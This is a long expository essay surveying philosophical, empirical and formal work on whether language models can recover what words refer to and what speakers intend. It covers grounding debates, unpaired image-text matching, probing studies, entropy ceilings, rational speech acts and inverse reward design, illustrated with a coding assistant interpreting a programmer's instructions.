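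The standard objection is that relations among words don't determine what the words refer to. People on Earth and Twin Earth draw the same inferences from "water" but use it to refer to different liquids, H2O and XYZ. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject defining meaning by conceptual roles, as part of their case that models' outputs are meaningless. But the Twin Earth objection has little force for instructions. If an assistant on Twin Earth ordered a bottle of water for its principal, the shop would deliver XYZ, which is what she wanted.

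A more serious gap appears when a system has to apply a word to something new. A model may have learned that dogs are mammals, that they bark and that people walk them, and still be unable to locate the dog in a photograph.

### Matching the structure of text to the structure of the world

Søgaard thinks text can help here too. A language model represents words as vectors, and the distances between the vectors form a pattern. Abdou and colleagues compared the pattern for colour words in three text-trained models with a standard map of how people perceive colours, and found a modest but statistically significant resemblance. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions inside models that track where places are and when events happened. If the pattern among words is close enough to the pattern among things, one could match the two and find out which word goes with which thing, without anyone pointing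 to the things. Søgaard distinguishes weak reference, which connects words to some other representation such as images, from strong reference, which connects them to the world itself, and he claims evidence only for the weak kind.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, objects that structural resemblances are very common and often mean nothing. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog's brain would not represent asteroids. A subtler problem is that a model's colour vectors may mirror how people use colour words, and resemble the colours themselves only because that usage does. Williams therefore requires that the system *exploit* the resemblance, meaning that its processing depends on the relations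 between its internal states and its success depends on how well those relations match the world.

Some evidence supports the first condition. Merullo and colleagues found that models answering questions about capitals add a particular vector partway through their processing. When the researchers added the same vector for other countries, it pushed the output from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". It often raised the capital's rank without changing the final answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

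The second condition is harder to test because it depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. Williams argues that a model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", since people would go on writing that, whereas a model trained on ratings of truthfulness would fail if it gave the same answer. Chen and colleagues pushed models' internal states away from a city's true coordinates and found that the models got worse at naming its country. Williams objects that they checked the answers against the map, although the models had learned only to predict text. Chen and colleagues also did not compare this result with the effect of disturbing only word associations. "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", so an experiment could in principle distinguish the two effects.

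Søgaard thinks that models do exploit the resemblance, because they use distances between vectors to draw inferences and tend to perform better when their structure is closer to that of other languages or knowledge bases. He also objects to letting a model's training history decide whether it refers. If training on feedback left a model's parameters unchanged, we would have to say that only one of two identical models refers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière do give history this role. They hold that a system's internal states can refer only if they were selected for carrying information that guides successful behaviour, and that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

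Søgaard seems right about the identical models, as far as recovering intent is concerned. Two assistants that respond in the same way to every instruction understand the programmer equally well, whatever their internal states represent. But Williams's worry about side effects still matters in practice, because a model that has learned how people write about something will make mistakes where people write about it inaccurately.

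### Photographs and captions that nobody paired

In Bender and Koller's photograph case, a model trains on text and on pictures with nothing to connect them. Researchers have now tried something close to this. They take two separately trained models, one trained on images and one on text, and look for a match between their vectors (embeddings). The two models' coordinates are unrelated, so researchers can't directly compare a picture's vector with a word's, but they can compare the distances between picture vectors with the distances between word vectors.

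Suppose we have three heaps of photographs. Heap 1 is 0.2 from heap 2 and 0.9 from heap 3, and heaps 2 and 3 are 0.8 apart. In the text, "cat" is 0.25 from "dog" and 0.85 from "airplane", and "dog" is 0.75 from "airplane". There are six ways to assign the words to the heaps. For each one, we add up the squared differences between the heap distances and the corresponding word distances. Assigning "cat", "dog" and "airplane" to heaps 1, 2 and 3 gives 0.0075. Swapping "cat" and "dog" gives 0.0275, and every other assignment gives more than 0.6. So the distances clearly identify the airplane heap, but only slightly favour the right answer about the cats and dogs. If cats and dogs were equally far from airplanes, the distances couldn't separate them at all.

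In general, let *X*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between heaps *i* and *j*, and *Y*(*a*, *b*) the distance between words *a* and *b*. The method searches for the assignment π that minimises the sum of (*X*(*i*, *j*) − *Y*(π(*i*), π(*j*)))² over all pairs of heaps. Ten categories have 3,628,800 possible assignments, and the number grows so fast that larger problems need approximate methods.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with 32 vision models and 27 language models. On two sets of images with ten categories each, the best vision model correctly matched up to 80% of the categories on one set and 100% on the other, compared with 10% by chance. The researchers had helped the method by sorting the photographs by category beforehand. When an algorithm sorted them without labels, the best combination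 of models put the right word on 51.1% of the photographs, again compared with 10% by chance.

They also reported high accuracy on some larger sets of categories, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they used the true pairing to choose categories that the two models arranged alike. The result shows that such sets exist, but not that anyone could find them without already knowing the pairing.

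Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, match individual photographs and captions. Their method works roughly as follows.

1. Divide the image vectors into 30 clusters, and the text vectors into another 30.
2. Match the clusters by their internal relations, much as in the example above. Repeat this with different samples and average the results.
3. Use the matched clusters to make a provisional pairing of images with captions.
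4. Find the rotation that brings the paired vectors as close together as possible.
5. Pair the images and captions again according to how close they now are, find a new rotation, and repeat for 100 rounds.

The score is the fraction of candidates that end up closer than the true match, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect system gives 0. The blind method averaged 0.154 over 21 pairs of models, while CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 0.0006. Out of a thousand captions, the blind method would on average rank about 154 above the right one, and CLIP fewer than one. When the photographs and captions came from different collections, so that the training material contained no true pairs, the blind method's average was 0.236.

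The method identifies the general subject of a picture well but its details poorly. On the set of ten categories where sorting without labels had given 51.1% at best, it labelled 47.4% of images correctly on average across models, and 79.6% with one good combination. On a hundred categories from the larger ImageNet collection, the right label was among its first five guesses 26.5% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. A few known pairs help a great deal. With only 20, the method matched or beat five of the seven rival methods that used 1,000.

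Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, found that much of the remaining error came from relying on one model at a time. They ran the same photographs through seven versions of vision models and the same captions through three text models, combined the results on each side, and matched the two combinations. No photograph had its own caption among the texts. The average error fell from 0.1457 to 0.0099. Runs with an error above 0.05, which they counted as failures, fell from 68 of 105 to none. Average accuracy at labelling images from ten further collections rose from 10.9% to 19.6%. Guessing would get about 3%, going by the number of categories in each collection.

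These results seriously weaken the photograph case as an argument about what the data contain. The text and pictures together contain enough information to work out many of the connections between them, although Bender and Koller thought it ridiculous to expect a system to do this when nothing in its training connected the two. Julian Michael's octopus needed somebody on shore to show it what the ends of each scale looked like, but for broad categories it might have been able to work this out by looking around.

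But a separate algorithm did the matching, using both sets of vectors, so the experiments don't show that a language model would find the match by itself. It couldn't do so from text alone, because half of the evidence is photographs. The texts were also mostly captions, written to describe pictures. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers warn that much of the text on the web doesn't describe visual scenes and may match less well. They also note that some concepts, such as freedom of speech, may have no counterpart among images.

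It is not clear why the two structures agree. Some researchers think that models are converging on a fundamental level of reality. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, reject this and point out that the agreement could come from the algorithms, from human brains or from conditions on Earth. The last two possibilities are harmless for a system that takes instructions, because its principals are people on Earth and it needs a structure that reflects how such people see things.

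### What a model can learn about running programs

In Bender and Koller's Java case, a model that has seen only programs must give a program's output. Jin and Rinard ran an experiment fairly close to this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024). They trained a model from scratch on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program followed a few pairs of grids showing the robot's surroundings before and after the program ran. The model was trained only to predict the next token.

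Jin and Rinard then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations, to identify the robot's state partway through a program. The model's training data never included these intermediate states, yet the probe became more accurate as the model's training went on. To test whether the probe had learned to run the programs itself, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands, such as making "turn right" mean turning left, and trained new probes to predict the states that would result. These probes were less accurate, which suggests that the model's activations contained information about what the original commands did.

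The training data contained inputs and outputs, which Bender and Koller's case rules out, so the experiment doesn't refute their claim as they stated it. But it shows that a model can learn about states that are absent from its training data if the data includes what comes before and after them, which is roughly what Michael's argument about latent variables implies.

Later work mostly gives models more of this evidence. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (2025), trained models on step-by-step records of running programs. The models then predicted the output of short Python functions correctly about 80% of the time. Meta also trained its Code World Model (2025) on records of running Python programs. Both sets of records included inputs, outputs and the values in between. These two projects are good evidence that a model can learn from text what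 programs do, provided that the text includes what happened when they ran.

None of these experiments tests the Java case in its strict form, but this may not matter much for coding assistants. Ordinary public code includes unit tests and comments that show sample results. Removing them would take effort and make the assistant worse.

### Instructions about files and code

The programmer's assistant has an easier task than a model looking at photographs, because most of what the programmer refers to is text. When she mentions "the failing tests", the assistant can read the log of the last test run, find the names of the tests that failed and search the files for exact matches. As with Luke's library catalogue, the assistant can find the right thing by its name without knowing what it looks like. Even "here" is often easy to interpret when the assistant is working in a particular folder.

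To repair the program, the assistant also has to know what the code does. It can predict some of this, and can find out the rest by running the code if its principal lets it. The result is text, but it depends on what the program did, so it gives the assistant evidence that its training didn't contain. Williams treats a system that acts in a web browser as an intermediate case between text-bound models and robots, and an assistant that edits and runs files seems to belong there too.

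To understand the request, the assistant mainly needs to know how bills and customers, which are outside the files, relate to each other and to the code, for example that a discount lowers the total. To notice that a test uses an out-of-date tax rate, it needs to know the current rate, which a government has presumably published in writing. Reference becomes an obstacle when an instruction concerns a particular physical thing that no available text describes, such as the printer next to the programmer's desk that cuts off the last line of every bill.

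Knowing exactly which tests she means doesn't tell the assistant what to do with them.

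## How much of an intended meaning an utterance can carry

Several researchers have tried to prove how much a system can work out from text about what people mean. Their earlier theorems concern what a learner could infer from a large body of text, while a more recent one concerns what anyone, however well trained, could infer from a single message.

### Learning from assertions

Bender and Koller conceded that unit tests might help a learner work out some of what programs do. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked whether that help is enough, even for a perfect learner with unlimited data. They reduced the unit test to an assertion, which states that two expressions have the same value in a given piece of surrounding text. A line in the billing tests that reads `assert total(order) == 90` is an assertion. Programmers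 mostly write assertions they expect to hold, so a large body of code is indirect evidence about which expressions are equal. Merrill and colleagues made this evidence as strong as they could by letting the learner ask whether any two expressions are equal in any surrounding text and always get a correct yes or no.

The learner has to *emulate* the language, but it does not have to identify what "90" refers to. Emulation takes two steps. First, the learner turns each expression into its own representation, making any number of queries as long as it eventually stops. Then a separate procedure, which can't make queries, takes the representations of two expressions and must always decide correctly whether they have the same value in a given surrounding text.

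This is possible for any *strongly transparent* language, meaning one in which an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. Sums of whole numbers are an example, since "2+6" is 8 both on its own and inside "2+6+4". The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, asks whether each one equals the expression, and stores the position of the first match. "2+6" and "5+3" both lead to "8", so they get the same number, and the second procedure only has to compare numbers. The search always ends, because in the worst case it reaches the expression itself.

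Most programming languages aren't transparent, because "x" can be 2 in one function and 50 in another. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages in which this causes the learner to fail. In the billing software, a comparable case would be a rule that orders below a certain total get free delivery. The learner isn't given the limit, and there may be no limit at all, in which case every order qualifies. It has to represent the expression "this order qualifies" so that the second procedure can determine, for any total, whether the expression is true.

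Suppose there is no limit. The learner asks about totals of 10, 500 and a million, and the answer is yes each time. It has to stop asking at some point, and a limit just above the largest total it tried would have produced the same answers. So it ends up with the same representation in both cases, and in one of them it will be wrong about larger orders. Merrill and colleagues compare the limit to a cryptographic key, because knowing it is necessary and sufficient to interpret every program in the language.

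This impossibility result has little to do with text. A learner that could run the programs would see the same yes or no for each total it tried, and would get stuck at the same point. A new employee who hadn't been told about the limit would get stuck there too. The proof also requires the learner to be right every time, over an unlimited range of numbers. If no order can exceed a million, the learner can find the limit in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues are mainly concerned with standing meaning, though they add that the theorem would hold even if the learner could ask about speakers' intents. They don't claim to have proved anything about English, which they expect to be, if anything, harder than code.

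### Two versions of a small logic

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether trained models follow the same pattern. They trained models from scratch on formulas built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". Each of the 819.2 million training strings equated two formulas with the same value, such as "(true and false) = (false or false)". Neither side was ever just "true" or "false", so no string directly stated a formula's value. They then used two probes, one simple and one more flexible, to predict from a model's activations whether two new formulas had the same value. For a model built like GPT-2, the simple probe was right 98.8% of the time and the flexible one 100%. On an untrained model, both stayed at chance.

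Wu and colleagues then changed the language so that "not true" or "not false" in one part of a formula reversed the meaning of "true" or "false" in certain other parts. The grammar stayed the same, but a word's value now depended on its surroundings. The two probes' accuracy fell to 79.9% and 82.5%. The second figure is an average over five runs, one of which failed completely. When the model, which was trained to predict the next token, filled in "true" or "false" itself without a probe, its accuracy fell less, from 97.0% to 91.1%. On the same test, a model trained to fill in blanks, as BERT is, dropped from 95.4% to 50.4%, which is chance.

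The simple probe's accuracy depended heavily on which strings were in the training text. When the strings only equated different formulas, the probe did no better than chance. Adding strings that equated each formula with itself raised accuracy to 92.7%, and also including every equation in both directions raised it to 98.8%. The first set of strings presumably contained enough information to sort the formulas into two groups, since no string linked a true formula to a false one, but the model didn't learn to do this.

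The same study also used English sentences about what people want. A woman may want to meet Yuri Gagarin without wanting to meet the first person in space, if she doesn't know that he was. Instructions raise the same problem. The programmer may want a certain test to pass without wanting the test with the out-of-date tax rate to pass, even though they are the same test. Probes on GPT-2-XL and BERT-large tested whether the models' representations showed when swapping one description for another changed a sentence's meaning. On sentences with a distracting second clause, the probes' accuracy was 50.4% and 51.0%, again about chance. Both models are long obsolete, so the results are weak evidence about present assistants.

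### Entailment from the probabilities of texts

People's choice of what to write next is another source of evidence. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) uses it to reach a more hopeful conclusion. The paper shows that a learner could work out from the probabilities of texts alone whether one sentence *entails* another, meaning that the second is true in every situation where the first is. The learner would need an ideal language model, one that has every probability exactly right.

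They begin with speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose colleagues write reports on the billing software, and it is equally likely that no test, one test or two tests fail. They can write "no test fails", "a test fails" or "two tests fail", or they can stop. If two tests fail, a colleague writes "a test fails", writes "two tests fail" or stops, each with probability 1/3. If one test fails, a colleague writes "a test fails" or stops, each with probability 1/2.

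The report "Two tests fail. A test fails." then has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. "Two tests fail. Two tests fail." has the same probability, which indicates that "two tests fail" entails "a test fails". In the other direction, the probabilities differ. "A test fails. Two tests fail." has probability 1/27, but "A test fails. A test fails." has probability 1/27 + 1/12, or about 0.12, because a colleague could also write it when only one test fails.

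Nobody writes reports like that, so Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen moved on to what they call Gricean speakers. These prefer sentences that tell the listener something new and avoid sentences that are costly, for example because they are long. After "two tests fail", the sentence "a test fails" adds nothing, so how likely a speaker is to write it, compared with stopping, depends only on its cost. The same is true of writing "a test fails" twice in a row. Hence *x* entails *y* exactly when

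*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$),

where $ marks the end of the text. Anyone with the exact probabilities could check this equation without knowing what a test is.

The proof requires speakers who gain nothing by repeating themselves, and it requires perfect probabilities, which are very hard to get. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated that, for four-word sentences, getting them by counting would take a corpus of about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly what GPT-3 trained on. For ten-word sentences, it would take about 10¹⁷. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the equation depends partly on how often people write the same sentence twice in a row. People hardly ever do that, so ordinary training does little to make the model's estimate of it accurate.

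Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using sentence pairs that people had labelled. It detected entailment well above chance on the general data sets, and tended to work better with models that predicted text better. But the pattern was the opposite of what the theory predicts, because entailed sentences were unusually likely to come next rather than unusually unlikely. Only some constructions, such as sentences joined by "and" or "or", followed the original prediction.

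The likely reason is that people repeat themselves. In six collections of books, reviews, news and other web text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. The researchers estimate that a speaker who avoided redundancy would write such a sentence less than once in 10,000. Real writers sum up, draw conclusions and restate things for emphasis. One reviewer complained of a lemon in his beer, then added that it was not an orange. Merrill, Wu and colleagues allow that errors in the models' probabilities could have caused the reversal instead. They also report a correction to the 2022 theorem, which can misclassify two sentences that nearly contradict each other as a case of entailment.

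So the text carries information about entailment, and models pick up some of it. But someone with only the text and the theory would have interpreted it backwards. The researchers noticed because they had human labels to compare with. Inferring meaning from a pattern in text requires knowing why people write as they do, and a text-only learner has to get that knowledge from somewhere too.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also proved a more general result that doesn't depend on Gricean speakers. A relation between meanings can be recovered from exact probabilities if and only if any two interpretations of the language that disagree about the relation give some text different probabilities. This is close to a formal answer to when text contains the information needed to recover the relation. It doesn't contradict the free-delivery example, because that learner has to stop after a finite number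 of questions, whereas this one has the exact probabilities of infinitely many texts. The proof gives no method for finding the relation, and there may be no computable one. The result also covers only standing meanings.

### Counting what an utterance leaves open

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, turn to what a speaker means on one occasion. They treat three things as uncertain quantities: the meaning *M* that the speaker intends, the utterance *U*, and the context *C*. (Bender and Koller used *M* and *C* for something else.)

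Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. Four equally likely options give two bits, because two yes-or-no questions can identify the right one. H(*M*) is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the options, where *p* is each option's probability. If nine in ten programmers who write "make the failing tests pass" want the code fixed and one in ten wants the tests deleted, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits.

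H(*M*|*U*) is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains once the listener has the utterance, and H(*M*|*U*,*C*) is what remains once the listener knows the context as well. The difference between them is what the context contributes beyond the utterance. Information theorists call it conditional mutual information and write it I(*M*;*C*|*U*):

I(*M*;*C*|*U*) = H(*M*|*U*) − H(*M*|*U*,*C*).

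Moving one term across gives the equation on which Cheng and Cotterell build:

H(*M*|*U*) = H(*M*|*U*,*C*) + I(*M*;*C*|*U*).

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the whole situation. Cheng and Cotterell assume it is small because people usually understand each other. If it is small, context could resolve most of an utterance's ambiguity.

Speakers have good reasons to leave a lot open. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) argue in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* that any efficient communication system will be ambiguous if context is informative about meaning. A programmer who spells out what her colleague already knows is wasting effort. Some of the missing information is in the neighbouring words. *Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context* (2020) reports that in all 18 languages studied, words with more possible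 meanings tend to occur where the context narrows down the word more. This evidence only concerns the senses of words, and an instruction can be ambiguous even when every word in it is clear.

### A ceiling on correct guesses

Suppose the programmer wants one of four things, all equally likely: the program repaired, the tests removed, the failures explained, or more tests written. For either of the first two she writes "make the failing tests pass", and for either of the others she writes "look into the tests". The utterance removes one of the two bits of uncertainty about her intent, so H(*M*|*U*) = 1. A reader must guess between two equally likely intents and will be right half the time.

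Cheng and Cotterell's ceiling applies to any number of meanings with any probabilities. It comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result that we can derive by asking how much information it would take to correct a guess at the meaning. Let *p* be the probability that the guess is right and *k* the number of possible meanings.

1. Someone who knows the answer first tells the guesser whether the guess is right. On average this takes H₂(*p*) bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*.
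2. If the guess is wrong, she adds which of the other *k* − 1 meanings is the right one. This takes at most log₂(*k* − 1) bits, and she has to do it with probability 1 − *p*.

After this the guesser knows the meaning, so the two steps together must cover all the uncertainty that the utterance left:

H(*M*|*U*) ≤ H₂(*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(*k* − 1).

Rearranging gives the ceiling:

*p* ≤ 1 − (H(*M*|*U*) − H₂(*p*)) / log₂(*k* − 1).

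Since *p* appears on both sides, one has to solve for it numerically. A language model can't exceed the ceiling by processing the utterance better, because anything it computes from the utterance alone contains no more information about the meaning than the utterance did.

In the programmer's case, H(*M*|*U*) is 1 and *k* is 4, and the largest *p* that satisfies the inequality is about 0.81. The highest *p* a guesser can achieve is 0.5, so the ceiling is correct but loose. The inequality uses only the fact that one bit is missing. One bit would also be missing if one intent had probability 0.81 and the other three shared the rest equally, and then a guesser could be right 81% of the time.

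Context can supply the missing bit. If the reader knows whether the company has just dropped the discount scheme, and this determines whether she wants the tests removed, then H(*M*|*U*,*C*) is 0 and the reader can be right every time.

### Dropped pronouns and colour chips

Cheng and Cotterell first checked the ceiling on artificial languages in which some symbols had a fixed meaning and others had meaning only in context. They then tried two tasks with real language, using six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three trained on text and three that also handled images. In each case they fed the model the utterance alone and trained a small network, the decoder, to predict the meaning from the model's activations.

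Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the listener can supply it. After dinner, someone may ask "have chewing gum?" and mean "do you have chewing gum?" From a collection of Chinese television subtitles, Cheng and Cotterell kept 904,996 utterances with exactly one pronoun, which the speaker had dropped in 20.3% of cases. The decoder chose among 12 pronouns and was trained and scored on a random sample of 50,000 utterances. A baseline that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" is right 85% of the time. The paper gives the calculated ceiling on accuracy as 93% in one place and 94% in another. All six models scored below that ceiling, and none did much better than the baseline.

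Cheng and Cotterell infer that the utterance carries little information about which pronoun is missing. That may be true, but their ceiling can't show it, because they calculated it as if there were only 13 possible utterances, one for each pronoun and one for no pronoun. The models were given the whole sentence, and a question about chewing gum is more likely to be about "you" than about "I". The rest of the sentence can only reduce the uncertainty, so the ceiling for the models' actual input may be higher. With only the 13 forms, however, nobody could reach 0.93, and if "I" is the most commonly dropped pronoun, the baseline is already the best possible strategy.

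The second task uses a game in which two people see the same three colour chips. One describes a target chip, for example as "darkish red", and the listener tries to click on it. Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. The decoder had to work out the target's colour from the description without seeing the chips. They counted a guess as correct if it came within 0.2 of the true colour, with each of the three dimensions of colour scaled from 0 to 1. The calculated ceiling was 0.70, and all the models again fell below it.

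Colours vary continuously, so this ceiling needs an extra step. Cheng and Cotterell choose reference colours at least two tolerances apart, assign every colour to the nearest one, and apply the first ceiling to the task of naming the right reference colour. Their proof wrongly assumes that a guess within the tolerance always leads to the right reference colour. For example, on a single dimension with reference points at 0, 2 and 4 and a tolerance of 1, a guess of 1.1 is well within the tolerance of a true value of 0.9, but the guess is assigned to 2 and the true value to 0. A decoder can therefore be accurate more often than the formula allows, so 0.70 is a reasonable benchmark but not a proven maximum. The theorem for separate meanings, such as pronouns or the programmer's four intents, doesn't have this problem.

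### What the ceiling has to do with training

Cheng and Cotterell conclude that systems trained on forms without context learn "provably impoverished representations" of what speakers intend. But the theorem does not depend on how the system was trained. It applies equally to the programmer's closest colleague if someone hands him her instruction on a slip of paper without saying who wrote it or when. It also applies to models trained on images or human ratings, which is why the three image models were no exception.

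The decoder trained on thousands of utterances paired with their true meanings, help that no text-only learner gets. The theorem limits how much meaning the signal carries, so it applies even to a listener with this help. It leaves open whether a learner that saw only text could find the mapping from utterances to meanings for itself, which Bender and Koller deny.

The same goes for knowing what people usually mean. If nine in ten programmers who write "make the failing tests pass" want a repair, a reader who knows this can interpret the instruction correctly nine times in ten without any context. The entropy in the ceiling already accounts for such frequencies. A text-only system would have to learn them from its training text.

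Cheng and Cotterell acknowledge that larger models might come closer to the ceiling. They couldn't exceed a correctly calculated ceiling, but a different one could apply to an assistant in use, because it rarely sees an instruction in isolation.

### Written and unwritten context

Cheng and Cotterell define context to include the earlier conversation, but they withheld it in their experiments. The decoder for the pronoun task got one subtitle at a time, although the preceding subtitles are also text and would often show who is talking to whom. The colour data record the three chips as numbers, which could have been included in a prompt. A coding assistant normally has the earlier conversation, the project's files and the log of the last test run.

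We can therefore split the context into *W*, the written part that the assistant can read, and *X*, everything else. The chain rule for mutual information lets us count the two contributions one after the other:

I(*M*;*C*|*U*) = I(*M*;*W*|*U*) + I(*M*;*X*|*U*,*W*).

The first term on the right is what the written context adds to the utterance. The second is what the unwritten context would still add for someone who had already read the written part. An assistant that reads *W* no longer faces the first term, so its remaining uncertainty is

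H(*M*|*U*,*W*) = H(*M*|*U*,*W*,*X*) + I(*M*;*X*|*U*,*W*).

This is the quantity to use in the ceiling for a deployed assistant. If people who know the whole situation would understand the instruction, the first term on the right is close to zero, and the second term limits the assistant.

In the programmer example, the assistant is missing one bit about her intent. If the project's change log records that the discount scheme has gone, the written context supplies the whole bit, and unwritten context, such as her team's discussion of the scheme over lunch, adds nothing. If nobody wrote the decision down, the written context supplies nothing and the assistant has to guess between two intents. If the log is unreliable and points to the right intent nine times in ten, whichever intent she has, it supplies about 0.53 bits and leaves 0.47 missing, and the best possible accuracy is 90%.

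How much each of the two parts of the context contributes depends on which is counted first, because they can overlap or depend on each other. A note that reads "delete the tests for everything we agreed to drop" may be useless to someone who doesn't know what the team agreed. The amount of working life that goes unrecorded is a poor measure of the assistant's handicap, because most of it is irrelevant to the instruction and much of the rest has left some trace in the files.

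Cheng and Cotterell's model also assumes that the speaker and the listener share a context, which is often false for an assistant. The programmer may word her instruction as she would for a colleague who was at the lunch, and it will seem clear to her. The missing bit then stays in *X* until she types a sentence about the discount scheme, unprompted or because the assistant asks.

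## Treating instructions and reward specifications as evidence

An assistant that cannot see all of the programmer's context can still treat her choice of words as evidence about what she wants, because she might well have written something else if she had wanted something else. The same goes for an engineer who writes a reward function. On this view, a specification is evidence about the goal rather than the goal itself, and the system has to infer the goal from what the person wrote.

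Treating a specification as evidence of a person's goal requires a model of how people choose specifications, given what they want, and a *prior*, which is how probable each goal was before taking the specification into account. For each goal, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that a person with that goal would have written this specification, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

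### Why she chose those words

The rational speech acts model expresses Grice's account of listeners mathematically. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes its simplest version, which has three layers. In the formulas below, *i* is an intent, *u* is an utterance, and ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still need to be rescaled to sum to 1.

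A literal listener considers only whether the words fit the intent, where fit(*u*, *i*) is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't:

*L*₀(*i* | *u*) ∝ *P*₀(*i*) × fit(*u*, *i*)

A speaker prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the right intent, minus their cost *C*(*u*), such as the effort of typing them. The number α measures how consistently she picks the best one:

*S*(*u* | *i*) ∝ exp(α × (log *L*₀(*i* | *u*) − *C*(*u*)))

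Finally, a pragmatic listener reasons back from the utterance to the intent, using the prior *P*(*i*):

*L*₁(*i* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*i*) × *S*(*u* | *i*)

Suppose the programmer wants either a repair or a deletion, and can write either "make the failing tests pass" or "delete the failing tests". For simplicity, we count the first message as fitting both intents. The second fits only deletion. If we ignore the effort of producing an utterance and set α to 1, the speaker chooses each utterance with probability proportional to *L*₀, and the calculation goes as follows.

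1. On reading "make the failing tests pass", the literal listener gives each intent a probability of 1/2. On reading "delete the failing tests", it gives deletion a probability of 1.
2. A programmer who wants a repair has only one message that fits, so she sends it with probability 1. For one who wants a deletion, the two messages score 1/2 and 1. Dividing by their sum, she writes "make the failing tests pass" with probability 1/3 and "delete the failing tests" with probability 2/3.
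3. With equal priors, the pragmatic listener who reads "make the failing tests pass" gives repair a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and deletion a weight of 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17. Repair therefore gets 0.5 / 0.67 = 0.75.

If the pragmatic listener knows that 95% of programmers in this position want a repair, the weights become 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for repair and 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 0.017 for removing the tests. The probability of repair is then 0.95 / 0.967, or about 0.98. On the day the discount scheme ends, the prior for repair might be only 0.1. The weights are then 0.1 and 0.3, which puts the probability of repair at 0.25, and the listener should conclude that she probably wants the tests removed.

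The figure of 0.75 depends on the assumptions about the speaker. If she picks the best message more consistently, with α at 4, it rises to 0.94. If she is reluctant to put an order to delete tests in writing, and that reluctance halves the weight of the second message, it falls to 0.67. The set of messages she could have written matters even more. A programmer who wants a repair could also write "repair the program", which fits only that intent. Once we add this message, she writes "make the failing tests pass" with probability 1/3 whichever intent she has, so reading it leaves the listener's prior unchanged.

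So the model explains how a listener can infer more from an utterance than its conventional meaning, but for an instruction like this one, the listener may get most of the answer from knowing what programmers usually want.

### Reading a reward function the same way

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this reasoning to reward functions, comparing the engineer who designs a reward to the speaker in models of pragmatic inference. It assumes that engineers choose a reward function that leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. The function may or may not work well in situations they did not consider.

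"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer named Alice who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects grass and dirt but doesn't think of lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it. A robot that treats this function as the goal may drive straight through any lava it meets.

The formula needs some notation. Let *v* be the weights in the reward function Alice wrote, such as a bonus for the target and a penalty for each step on grass, and *w* the weights that would express what she really wants. *M* is the environment she had in mind. Let φ(*v*) be a list of averages: how many steps on dirt, on grass and so on a robot would take in *M* if it followed *v*. The true value of that behaviour is *w* · φ(*v*), which means multiplying each average by its true weight and adding up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice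 is more likely to write a reward function the better the behaviour it produces in *M*:

*P*(*v* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp(β *w* · φ(*v*))

The number β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

*P*(*w* | *v*, *M*) ∝ [exp(β *w* · φ(*v*)) / *Z*(*w*)] × *P*(*w*)

*Z*(*w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function she could have written. Dividing by it prevents the robot from favouring true weights that give a high score to everything.

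There is no lava in *M*, so the lava entry in φ is zero for every reward function Alice might have written. The true weight on lava therefore multiplies zero and affects neither the exponential nor *Z*(*w*), which leaves only the prior, *P*(*w*). If the lava weight is independent of the other terrain weights in that prior, reading the reward function does not change the robot's belief about lava.

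The robot's best action depends on this prior. Suppose that crossing the lava saves 4 points, that lava is ruinous with probability *p*, and that ruin subtracts 100 points. Crossing then gains 4 − 100*p* points on average, so the robot should go around whenever *p* exceeds 0.04.

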